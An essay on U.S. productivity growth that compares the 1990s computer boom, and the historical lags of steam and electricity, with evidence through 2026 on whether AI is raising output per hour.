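Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought the "new economy" was confined to a small part of the whole economy. Official figures in June 1999 showed that productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point since 1995. Gordon attributed 0.43 points of that to changes in how statisticians measured prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of inflation, more of any increase in spending counts as output, and productivity appears to grow faster.

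Some of the rest was cyclical. Firms do not hire in step with sales, so output per hour rises unusually fast when the economy is growing faster than it can sustain. After these two adjustments, all of the remaining acceleration came from computer manufacturing, which made up 1% of the economy. In the rest of durable manufacturing (cars, machinery and so on), productivity growth had slowed further.

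This version lasted only a few months. In October 1999 officials revised the national accounts. Gordon then recalculated and found that the underlying trend had risen by about half a percentage point, more than computer manufacturing could explain.

Gordon made a broader argument in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000). Output per hour had grown by 2.82% a year since the end of 1995, and Gordon now treated 0.54 of a percentage point as cyclical. Gordon conceded that the underlying trend was still 0.81 of a point faster than before, with most of the increase coming from making and buying computers. But in the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, the trend had risen by only 0.05 of a point after adjustments for price measurement and workers' skills. That was less than the new computers alone should have added, so underlying TFP growth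 there must have slowed. Most of the country's computers were in this part of the economy, and they seemed to have produced almost no return.

This result depends on the accuracy of the cyclical adjustment. Such adjustments are hard to make in the middle of a boom, and Oliner and Sichel chose not to attempt one.

Gordon also compared computers with the inventions of 1860 to 1900, such as electric light, the car and indoor plumbing, which Gordon credited with about sixty years of fast productivity growth. Computing power was getting cheaper very quickly, but people had limited time to use it, so each additional unit was worth less, and the greatest benefits were probably already in the past. Much of what people did on the internet replaced other activities, such as watching television or going to the library. Many companies built websites mainly to defend their sales, as the big bookshop chains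 did against Amazon.

### What later data showed

The 2001 recession was a good test of Gordon's cyclical adjustment. If the boom had temporarily added half a point to productivity growth, that growth should have dropped when the boom ended. It was 2.7% in 2001, which was respectable for a recession year, then 4.3% in 2002 and 3.8% in 2003, so Gordon had underestimated the trend.

The gains also spread beyond the factories. After 2000, companies spent less on computers, and both making and using them contributed less to growth. Productivity still grew faster because TFP was rising in other industries, including retailing and wholesaling. This is hard to reconcile with a narrow acceleration. It also does not fit the simplest form of the rival explanation, that cheap computers raise growth by encouraging heavy investment. Oliner and Sichel, and Jorgenson and Stiroh, had explained the late 1990s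 well, but a different process seems to have driven productivity growth after 2000.

Gordon's argument looks much better over the longer term. The acceleration lasted nine years, far short of sixty. His emphasis on computer manufacturing has also partly held up. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute the surge primarily to America's role in the global information technology industry. That would help explain why most other rich countries, which could buy the same machines, had no similar acceleration.

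### The projections

In July 1997 *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom", an article by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden about the world up to 2020. They wrote that growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years. That requires growth of about 6% a year, compared with a little under 5% in the world's best period, the decades after the Second World War. Between 1997 and 2019 the world economy grew by roughly 3% a year at market exchange rates, and somewhat faster after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. It roughly doubled over those years, whereas growth of 6% a year would have made it 3.6 times as large.

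Schwartz and Leyden called this a scenario, not a forecast, and listed ten things that might spoil it, including terrorism, an epidemic and new technologies that failed to raise productivity. They were right to expect rapid growth in Asia. But even the nine good years for American productivity did not bring world growth close to 6%.

The best-known official projection of the period came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget forecasts for Congress. In January 2001 it projected federal surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over fiscal years 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6 trillion.

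The economy was smaller than expected because far fewer people were working after the 2008 crisis, not because productivity fell short. Jorgenson and Stiroh report that in 2000 the CBO projected that output per hour would grow by 2.3% a year until 2010, after giving considerable weight to the possibility that the trend had changed. Output per hour actually grew by about 2.7% a year from 1999 to 2010, so the forecast was, if anything, too low. Some of that growth was not a sign of health, because it came in 2009 and 2010, when firms had laid off workers faster than their output fell.

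New laws accounted for more than two thirds of the difference between the projected surpluses and the actual deficits. The CBO has to assume that existing laws will stay in place, so the projected surpluses depended on Congress not using them. Congress then cut taxes, paid for two wars and increased other spending. Optimism about productivity played a part in these decisions. Greenspan told the Senate in January 2001 that faster productivity growth was the main reason the budget outlook had improved so much, and he supported a tax cut. Congress then treated the projected surplus as money it could hand out.

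Even Gordon, a sceptic, projected the good years forward. In 1999 he calculated that the economy could now grow by about 3% a year, and wrote that if this continued, the "crisis" in Social Security, the state pension system, was "put off for another century". The American economy grew by only about 2% a year over the next two decades.

The clearest failure came in 2008, when Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh looked back on the episode and projected that private productivity would grow by about 2.4% a year over the next decade. They knew that information technology had become less important since 2000 and that growth had recently slowed. Productivity in nonfarm business grew by an average of about 1.3% a year from 2008 to 2017.

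A projection made in 2000, after only four years of strong growth, held up for a decade. Jorgenson and his colleagues had much more data in 2008, but their projection was too high by about one percentage point a year. They expected growth only a little below its average since 1995, but the conditions behind that average had probably gone by 2008.

### Why the acceleration ended

Productivity growth began to slow before the 2008 financial crisis, falling from 2.9% in 2004 to 2.2% in 2005 and 1.1% in 2006. The crisis is a popular explanation for the slowdown, but it cannot explain why the slowdown began. It probably helps to explain why growth stayed so weak in the 2010s, because after 2008 companies had less money and fewer customers, so they invested less in equipment and research.

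Another possibility is that growth never slowed and statisticians failed to count new benefits, such as free online services. To account for the gap between actual output and the earlier trend, they would have to have missed about $10.9 trillion in output by 2018, or $95,000 per worker. Their errors would also have to have grown, since they missed things during the boom too. Jorgenson and Stiroh tested the effect of such errors in the 1990s by assuming that the prices of software and communications equipment fell much faster than officials reported. This raised estimated productivity growth in 1995–98 from 2.37% to 2.72%, but it also raised growth in 1990–95 from 1.37% to 1.65%, so the acceleration between the two periods hardly changed.

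A better explanation is the price of computers. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a consensus was forming soon after the boom that falling information technology prices were the key to it. Jorgenson and Stiroh had named the same condition in 2000. Official computer prices later fell much more slowly, and much of the manufacturing moved to Asia. Companies had less reason to replace their equipment, so they slowed their investment. Capital deepening added 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1997–2005 but only 0.7 in 2005–18.

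But capital deepening accounts for only about a third of the slowdown. Nearly all the rest came from TFP growth, which fell from 1.7% to 0.4% a year. Slower progress in making computers and chips explains some of that decline, but not the end of the gains in industries such as retailing.

Those gains most plausibly came from reorganisation, which a business can do only once. A retail chain that uses computers to track its stock, plan deliveries and run larger stores needs fewer hours of work for each sale. Its productivity rises each year while it makes the change, and it takes customers from less efficient shops. Once most of the trade has copied it or closed, productivity stays high but grows more slowly. Economists have not shown that this happened on a large enough scale to explain the whole fall in TFP growth.

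## Whether AI has raised productivity growth so far

American output per hour grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That was a percentage point faster than the average for 2005–19, but slower than the 3.1% a year of the boom that began in 1995. AI has probably contributed, but nobody can say with confidence how much, and the best-known optimists are mostly talking about the years ahead.

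### What the optimists expect

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, wrote in November 2025 that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", according to the Stanford Review, meaning that it would slow the rise in prices. He added that one more percentage point of annual productivity growth would double living standards within a generation. That is true only if ordinary growth continues as well. Growth of 1% a year takes 70 years to double living standards, but raising growth from 1.4% a year to 2.4% shortens the doubling time from 50 years to 29.

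As chair, Warsh has been more careful. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) called the present "a hinge point in history" and said the potential for substantially higher growth was rising. But his questions for the Fed to study included whether, and when, AI would cause a large and sustained rise in productivity.

Warsh gave the main argument for higher growth on 16 November, at a San Francisco conference for a Fed task force on productivity and jobs. He said AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that, if this happened widely, growth could stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026), Warsh thought this might distinguish AI from electricity and the internal combustion engine.

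A technology that speeds up research could have a lasting effect on productivity growth because it could keep producing new things to adopt. But growth would stay higher only if research sped up faster than new ideas became harder to find. Firms would also have to put the new ideas to use before the ideas could raise output per hour.

Warsh said that productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). He also described three scenarios, which he called illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, the gains reach both workers and owners of capital, and unemployment stays low. In another, growth is also high, but automation displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs. In the last, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows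 and later recovers, "but without the productivity gains".

The White House adviser Kevin Hassett compares the AI boom with the 1990s. The comparison appeals to people who want low interest rates, because Greenspan held off raising them in 1996 and turned out to be right about productivity. It is also fairly easy to test, because economists now understand the 1990s boom well.

### The official figures

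The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a first estimate of productivity growth some weeks after each quarter ends, and then revises it. The bureau expresses quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year.

| Quarter | Annual rate, first estimate | Annual rate, later estimate | Over the year, first estimate | Over the year, later estimate |
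|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 1.9% | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The latest revision, on 8 December 2026, raised third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that it followed an upgrade to annualized GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Annual rates magnify quarterly corrections roughly fourfold, so the bureau had found only about 0.3% more output per hour in the quarter than it first estimated.

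Revisions can also be downward. The bureau cut its estimate of output growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.6% to 1.5%. The trade paper Used Car News reported the first productivity estimate for that quarter under the headline *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and the later one under *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

Productivity growth was around 5% in the third quarter of 2025 but slowed almost immediately. Growth for the year was 2.4%, including 4.9% in the latest quarter and 2.1% in the one before, so the two earlier quarters must have averaged only about 1.3%.

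Comparisons over longer periods are more useful. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left its estimates of output unchanged. This raised estimated productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, which adds up to about 1.2% more output per hour over six years. Later revisions also made the productivity acceleration of the 1990s look larger.

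Productivity has therefore been growing faster for several years than it did in the 2010s, but the timing makes it hard to credit AI. The period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 introduced most people to AI chatbots. According to the CME Group, productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, though the bureau later lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%. AI models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026 and many more firms used them, but productivity growth did not rise.

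### How long it takes to detect a new trend

Quarterly productivity growth fluctuates for reasons unrelated to technology. Statisticians estimate output and hours from different surveys, and both contain errors. Firms' hiring also doesn't closely follow their sales. Gordon made this point about the late 1990s, and it applies to the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew quickly while employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month.

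Suppose quarterly productivity growth, expressed as an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around its trend. If the deviations in different quarters are independent, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 2.5/√n points. After four quarters that is 1.25 points, so an average of 2.4% is easily compatible with a trend of 1.4% or 3.4%.

A common rule is to believe in a change once it is at least twice the standard error. If the trend rises by d points, this takes about (2 × 2.5/d)² quarters:

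| Rise in the trend | Quarters needed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100 | 25 years |
| 1 point (1.4% to 2.4%) | 25 | 6 years |
| 1.6 points (1.5% to 3.1%, as in the 1990s) | 10 | 2½ years |
| 3 points | 3 | 9 months |

The table is approximate. Some errors cancel out, because overstating growth in one quarter makes the next quarter look worse, so long averages are more reliable than the formula implies. But a boom or slump can distort growth for several years in a row. Economists can also detect a change in productivity growth sooner by looking at wages, profits or individual industries, as Greenspan did.

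Even so, the 1990s fit the table quite well. Productivity accelerated at the end of 1995, and the best-known studies confirming it came out in 2000, after officials had revised the data. Economists were no quicker to notice when the faster growth ended. In the speech *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms*, Ferguson (2004), then the Fed's vice chair, described about eight years of significantly faster productivity growth. Within two years, growth had fallen well below the rate he described.

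The absence of a visible break in productivity growth is good evidence against a very large effect from AI so far, such as the first stage of explosive growth, but weak evidence against a smaller but still useful one. If AI had raised trend productivity growth by half a percentage point in 2024, the figures would look much as they do now.

### How much of the growth is due to AI?

A rough estimate of AI's share can start from what customers pay for it. At Jackson Hole, Warsh cited reports that the two leading AI laboratories were selling tokens, the units they use to charge for their models, at a rate of more than $100 billion a year. Sales had risen by over 500% in a year, which implies they were below $17 billion a year earlier. The increase of some $83 billion is about 0.26% of American GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion.

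The productivity gain depends on how much work that money replaces. If each dollar spent on tokens frees one dollar's worth of labour, and the workers do something equally valuable instead, output per hour rises by about 0.3%. The gain is 0.5% if each dollar frees two dollars' worth of labour, and about 1% if it frees four dollars' worth. AI could therefore account for about a tenth to two fifths of the past year's productivity growth.

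This calculation leaves out AI from other companies, and including it would raise the figures. It also counts foreign customers and people chatting for fun as American businesses, which makes the figures too high. Like Oliner and Sichel's method for computers in the 1990s, it assumes that firms get their money's worth, but a company whose managers want to be seen using AI may buy a lot of tokens and save very little.

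The higher estimates are also hard to reconcile with the official data. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in the latest year, and much less in 2024 when sales were far smaller, then growth from everything else must have slowed, which is possible but requires an extra assumption.

Executives report much larger gains. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) describes several of their statements at the San Francisco conference. Max Levchin, who runs the consumer lender Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. These are the same claim, since a fivefold rise in productivity means the same work takes a fifth of the time. If engineers made up a tenth of a company's costs, its total costs would fall by 8%. That would be a very good result for one company, but the gain would happen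 only once, and most of the economy employs few engineers.

Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said that software that transcribes appointments saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Official productivity would rise if those doctors saw more patients. But if they had been doing the paperwork at home in the evening, in hours nobody counted as work, the statistics might not change, even though the doctors would be much happier.

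Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. This may be the most important of the three. In the 1990s boom, efficient retailers raised productivity partly by taking customers from less efficient ones, and new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. But a count of new businesses doesn't measure how much they produce, and AI has also made it easier to start a business that produces little.

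Other factors could explain the faster productivity growth since 2019. Warsh pointed out that enough Americans changed jobs after the pandemic to leave employers and employees better matched. Workers who suit their jobs should produce more. Slow hiring is also not good evidence that AI is replacing people, because the supply of labour was barely growing. In August unemployment was 4.1% and claims for unemployment benefit were near their lowest in decades.

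### Building data centres

People often confuse the effect of using AI with the effect of building it. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, even though Warsh attributed more than half of the growth in business investment in 2026 to the AI buildout.

The two figures are compatible because most of the money is spent on imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on equipment from abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the $7 billion of imports. GDP therefore rises by $3 billion, mostly from construction, wiring and other local purchases.

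Furman put the gain at about 0.6% after including the stock market boom, which has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Both numbers are for the level of GDP, and much of the gain would disappear if companies stopped building and share prices fell. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Construction spending is also weak evidence about productivity, because it adds to hours worked as well as to output. The finished data centres can raise output per hour through capital deepening, and separating that effect from a real improvement in methods will take several years of data on total factor productivity.

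### Prices then and now

The comparison with the 1990s is weakest on prices. Computers were rapidly getting cheaper then, which encouraged firms to buy more of them, but in 2026 the AI boom has made equipment more expensive. Data-centre builders are competing with other buyers for huge quantities of chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Rugaber reports that this has raised the cost of phones, computers and other electronics, and that in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. If computer prices rise by 25%, a firm that spends $1 million gets only as much equipment as $800,000 used to buy. Some firms outside the AI industry will presumably put off replacing their machines.

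America also makes less of the equipment than it did in the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed about a third of that decade's acceleration in productivity to greater efficiency in making information technology. Much of today's hardware comes from abroad, so much of any similar gain would appear in other countries' statistics. But American companies design many of the most valuable chips, so the country keeps part of the gain.

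The optimists' best reply is that the comparison should use the price of finished work, such as a summary or a piece of code, rather than the price of chips. Businesses ultimately buy the work, and the price of having a model of a given ability do it has been falling quickly. Chip shortages also tend to end once manufacturers have built new factories. Falling prices could therefore still support an AI productivity boom, as they did in the 1990s, but so far the main effect on the rest of the economy has been higher hardware prices.

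Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, attributes this to timing. AI raises demand first, because companies have to build data centres before anyone can benefit from them, and raises supply later. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports that Jefferson did not say when supply would increase. Warsh did not mention inflation in San Francisco, although in August he had reported that consumer prices were rising by 3.7% a year, against the Fed's target of 2%.

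### What this means for interest rates

Greenspan's 1996 argument does not easily apply today. It depended on profits being healthy while labour costs appeared to be rising faster than prices. There is no such puzzle in 2026, because labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.8% in the year to the third quarter while consumer prices rose about twice as fast. Companies can therefore have wide profit margins without any unmeasured productivity growth.

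The low growth in labour costs is still good news because it suggests that wages are not causing the inflation. But higher productivity among office workers does not relieve a shortage of memory chips in the short run.

Monetary policy was also fairly tight already when Greenspan decided to wait before raising rates. The Fed's main rate was above 5% in 1996 and 1997, well above inflation. In November 2026 it was between 3.75% and 4%, or close to zero after subtracting inflation. Warsh said in August that he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive, and before the Fed's December meeting investors expected it to raise rates by a quarter of a point.

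Jefferson has raised a more basic objection to the idea that an AI boom justifies low rates. If productivity growth rises permanently, firms will expect better returns and want to borrow more to invest. People who expect to be richer may also save less. More borrowing and less saving would push interest rates up, even if inflation falls. Cheaper production could still let the Fed set a lower rate for a while, but someone who believes Warsh's best scenario should probably expect high inflation-adjusted interest rates.

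### What divides the growth forecasts

Even among people who reject explosive growth, expectations for the next decade or so differ widely. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while Warsh wrote in 2025 about an extra full point. Output per hour grew 1.4% a year in 2005–19. If AI added Acemoglu's figure to that rate, output per hour would be about 16% higher after ten years, compared with about 27% higher under Warsh's.

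Much of the disagreement is about how many industries AI can change. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who helps lead the Fed's task force, is one of AI's most enthusiastic investors, but he told the San Francisco conference that both "utopians and the doomers" would be disappointed. He thinks technology and media can change quickly, while regulation and weak competition hold back health care, education and housing. Because Americans spend so much on those three sectors, he thinks productivity growth may barely increase.

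Those barriers would limit the gains without necessarily causing stagnation. Suppose productivity never grows in the slow industries, which make up 40% of the economy, and grows by 3% a year in the other 60%, so that overall growth is 1.8%. If AI doubles growth in the fast industries to 6%, overall growth rises to 3.6%, a bigger acceleration than in the 1990s. Growth would then slow if the fast industries' products became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their income on them. If that share fell from 60% to 45%, overall growth would be 2.7%.

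The economy would stagnate, then, only if AI also did fairly little in the industries that are free to use it. Acemoglu's low estimate requires something like this. Warsh's best scenario assumes instead that AI will speed up research in many fields and that other firms will quickly adopt the results.

Andreessen may also be too pessimistic about the regulated industries. He said they "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", but doctors at Providence, a hospital system, already use AI for their paperwork. A rule that only a doctor may treat a patient does not stop software from writing up the notes. How much this matters depends on how much of the work in hospitals and schools is work that software can legally do, and on whether they use the time saved to treat and teach more people.

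## The delay between an invention and its measured benefit

Many AI optimists argue that great technologies normally show little effect on productivity figures at first, as AI has so far. They say firms spend heavily on a new technology for years or even decades and get little back, because it arrives before people know how to use it. If they are right, a sceptic who relies on the statistics of 2026 is making the same mistake as someone who dismissed electric motors in 1905.

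The history behind this reply is mostly sound, but it gives less support to optimism about AI than people often suppose.

### Solow's remark

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David became the best-known defender of the view that the gains were merely delayed. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists three explanations economists had offered. Statisticians might be missing some of the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or firms might need to make many other changes before computers raised productivity. David had favoured the third explanation since 1989, though he thought there was some truth in all three.

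A more mundane explanation is that firms still had few computers. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. David reckoned that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through its factories by 1900.

### How factories went electric

A typical factory in 1880 had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts connected the machines to the shafts, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

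Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883, at first mostly to replace steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off the motors in a department that had no work, and firms typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

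The next step, called unit drive, was to put a motor on each machine. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one motor driving the whole group. By 1901, though, manufacturers were often reporting that electric drive had raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Without shafts in the way, they could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. Workers had better light, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

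To get the full benefit of electric motors, a firm needed a new building. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe single-storey plants where materials moved through in a line, built lighter because they had no heavy shafts to support. But few owners wanted to abandon a serviceable factory. Toolmakers also took years to redesign their machines around motors, and cheap power from regional utilities became common only after about 1914. Unit drive spread widely in the 1920s, some forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations.

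The figures below are for American manufacturing. The growth rates follow from the productivity indexes that Devine reproduces.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Yearly growth of output per hour over the previous ten years | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% | 75 |

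Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade. Yet productivity growth slowed slightly in the first decade and increased fivefold in the second. The number of motors clearly can't explain this difference, but the way factories used them can explain at least part of it.

Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and hourly wages in industry after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, so employers had good reason to use labour more carefully. Ford's assembly line was spreading too, and the 1920s were a good time to borrow and build. David and Wright treat the surge as the joint result of electrification and this new labour market, which seems right. If so, part of the delay was a wait for events unrelated to electricity.

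### Steam took longer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses growth accounting and estimates that steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. The estimated contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50, peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70 and then fell to 0.21.

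Steam brought almost no measured benefit during most of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830, steam engines supplied no more power in Britain than water wheels did. Steam's main effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine, a lag twice as long as electricity's.

The reason was different, though, because British mill owners were waiting for a better engine, whereas American factory owners had good motors long before they had suitable factories. The yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830. It fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, after engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers. Railways had an effect sooner because their builders created a new system rather than fitting engines into an old one. Railways account for most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870.

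Steam's contribution also stayed small. Even at its peak, it was well below the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and related equipment added to American productivity growth in 1974–90, when Solow could not see their effect in the statistics. Crafts's estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as larger and better-placed factories, which were probably more important after 1850. Still, Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be how much people expected of computers. The benefits of an important technology can arrive late and never cause a dramatic acceleration in growth.

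### The productivity J-curve

David's account is about gains that had not yet happened. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures can also miss gains that firms are already making. A firm that adopts a major technology has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and often change what it sells. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work, but mostly don't count the lasting value it creates as output.

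Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them reorganise the business instead of making goods. The new procedures cost $2 million in lost output and are worth that much. Afterwards, they add $400,000 a year to output.

| | Before | Each year of reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced (measured) | $10m | $9m | $10.4m |
| New procedures created (unmeasured) | 0 | $1m | 0 |
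| Total output | $10m | $10m | $10.4m |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10% and then rises by almost 16%. Both changes are inaccurate, because the workers were as productive as ever during the reorganisation and the later gain is the return on a $2 million investment that nobody recorded. On a graph, the measured figures roughly form the letter J.

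For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on how fast the hidden investment is growing. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a lecture with the same title, gives a simple formula, which assumes that the stock of hidden assets grows as fast as ordinary capital:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here η is hidden investment as a share of total output. Suppose it is 5%, measured TFP grows by 1% a year and capital by 3%. If hidden investment grows by 20% a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 + 0.05 × (20 − 3), or 1.8%. If hidden investment stops growing, true TFP growth is 0.8%, and the official figure is slightly too high. A large but steady amount of hidden investment therefore causes little error in measured growth.

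Nobody records the value of a company's hidden assets, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its hidden ones. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. Using ratios like this, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017.

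The method assumes that share prices are right, so using it to defend high share prices would be circular. That assumption is a serious weakness in a boom. Anyone who had applied the method to internet companies in early 2000 would have found enormous apparent hidden assets, many of which vanished within two years.

The J-curve also does not explain the slowdown after 2004. Syverson finds an even larger slowdown in the adjusted figures than in the official ones.

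AI could now be making official growth figures noticeably too low. If firms spent one dollar on reorganising for each dollar of the past year's increase in token sales, official growth for the year would be about a quarter of a percentage point too low. If they spent five dollars, Syverson's illustrative ratio for AI investment, it would be 1.3 points too low. Nobody has measured the ratio, but the 1.3-point estimate is probably much too high because firms buy most tokens for everyday work.

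### Right about technology in 1929

Because of this delay, optimists can also be right about a technology but badly wrong about the next few years. In a 2003 article, *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, the economic historian Alexander Field argued that American technical progress was fastest in the 1930s. He estimated that total factor productivity outside farming and government grew by about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with about 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% in the long boom after the Second World War.

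Total factor productivity could rise during the Great Depression, while millions of people had no work, because idle workers don't count as labour. By 1941 American firms were producing at least a third more than in 1929 with hardly more hours of work. Factory productivity grew more slowly than in the 1920s, but transport, power supply and shops improved faster, helped by new roads and trucks. Companies also kept hiring researchers through the slump.

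Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later disputed Field's ranking. They re-estimated the figures using better data on workers' skills and covering more industries, and concluded that the 1930s did not have the century's fastest TFP growth. They also rejected the idea that electricity or any other single technology drove the period's growth. But progress in the 1930s was still rapid, which is enough for the argument here.

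Hoover's committee was therefore right to be impressed by research and better methods. Someone who predicted in 1929 that Americans would soon produce much more per hour would have been correct, but might still have lost both their job and their savings by 1933.

### When is a delay evidence?

People can use the argument from delay to excuse any absence of evidence. If a technology has shown no measured benefit after five years, they can reply that electricity took forty, and if it has shown none after forty, that steam took eighty.

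The argument that benefits take time to appear also relies on examples of successful technologies. Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they eventually brought benefits, but technologies that never did also had disappointing early years. In the 1960s many airlines and aircraft makers expected supersonic jets to take over long-distance travel. Concorde entered service in 1976, and only 14 Concordes ever flew for airlines. An enthusiast in 1980 could have said that the benefits would come once airports and routes had adapted.

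Weak early figures are a slightly bad sign for a technology. Suppose 90% of great technologies and all failures look weak in the early statistics. Someone who gave a technology a 50% chance of being great should lower that to about 47% after seeing weak statistics. The change is so small that optimists are right to say sceptics shouldn't make much of the early figures.

David thought the history of electricity showed that it was too soon in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, but he didn't think it showed that a surge had to follow. He warned that firms could waste a lot of money on "blind alleys", methods that they later abandon. Productivity did accelerate in 1995, eight years after Solow's remark, which supports David's argument. However, a single success doesn't make the argument reliable, and the faster growth lasted only nine years.

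The argument is much more useful if its supporters say what they expect to see before the national figures improve. If they are right, gains should appear first in the firms that reorganised most, and firms that merely bought the technology should gain little. Evidence from electrification roughly supports this. David and Wright find that in the 1920s output per unit of capital rose most in the industries where electrification had gone furthest, though their evidence covers industries rather than individual firms. Bakker and his co-authors would also dispute how much of the growth electricity caused.

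For AI, researchers could compare a firm before and after it reorganises, or compare branches that reorganise at different times. Comparing firms that reorganised with firms that did not would be misleading, because well-run companies are more likely to reorganise and would probably have grown faster anyway.

The J-curve also implies that firms in the middle of reorganising should look worse than their competitors for a while and spend many paid hours on retraining and redesign. If few firms are doing this work, hidden investment can't explain weak figures. Optimists should also give a date, such as 2032, because a forecast that the benefit will come "eventually" can't be proved wrong.

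### Is AI spreading faster?

People are adopting AI far faster than factories adopted motors. An office worker can use a chatbot on a computer or phone he or she already has, without new wiring or machinery. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in an August 2024 survey that almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20% after a similar time.

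Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7% of American firms used AI in the autumn of 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. The share was a little under a fifth around the start of 2026, but part of that jump is artificial because the bureau had broadened its question to cover any business function. Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of users.

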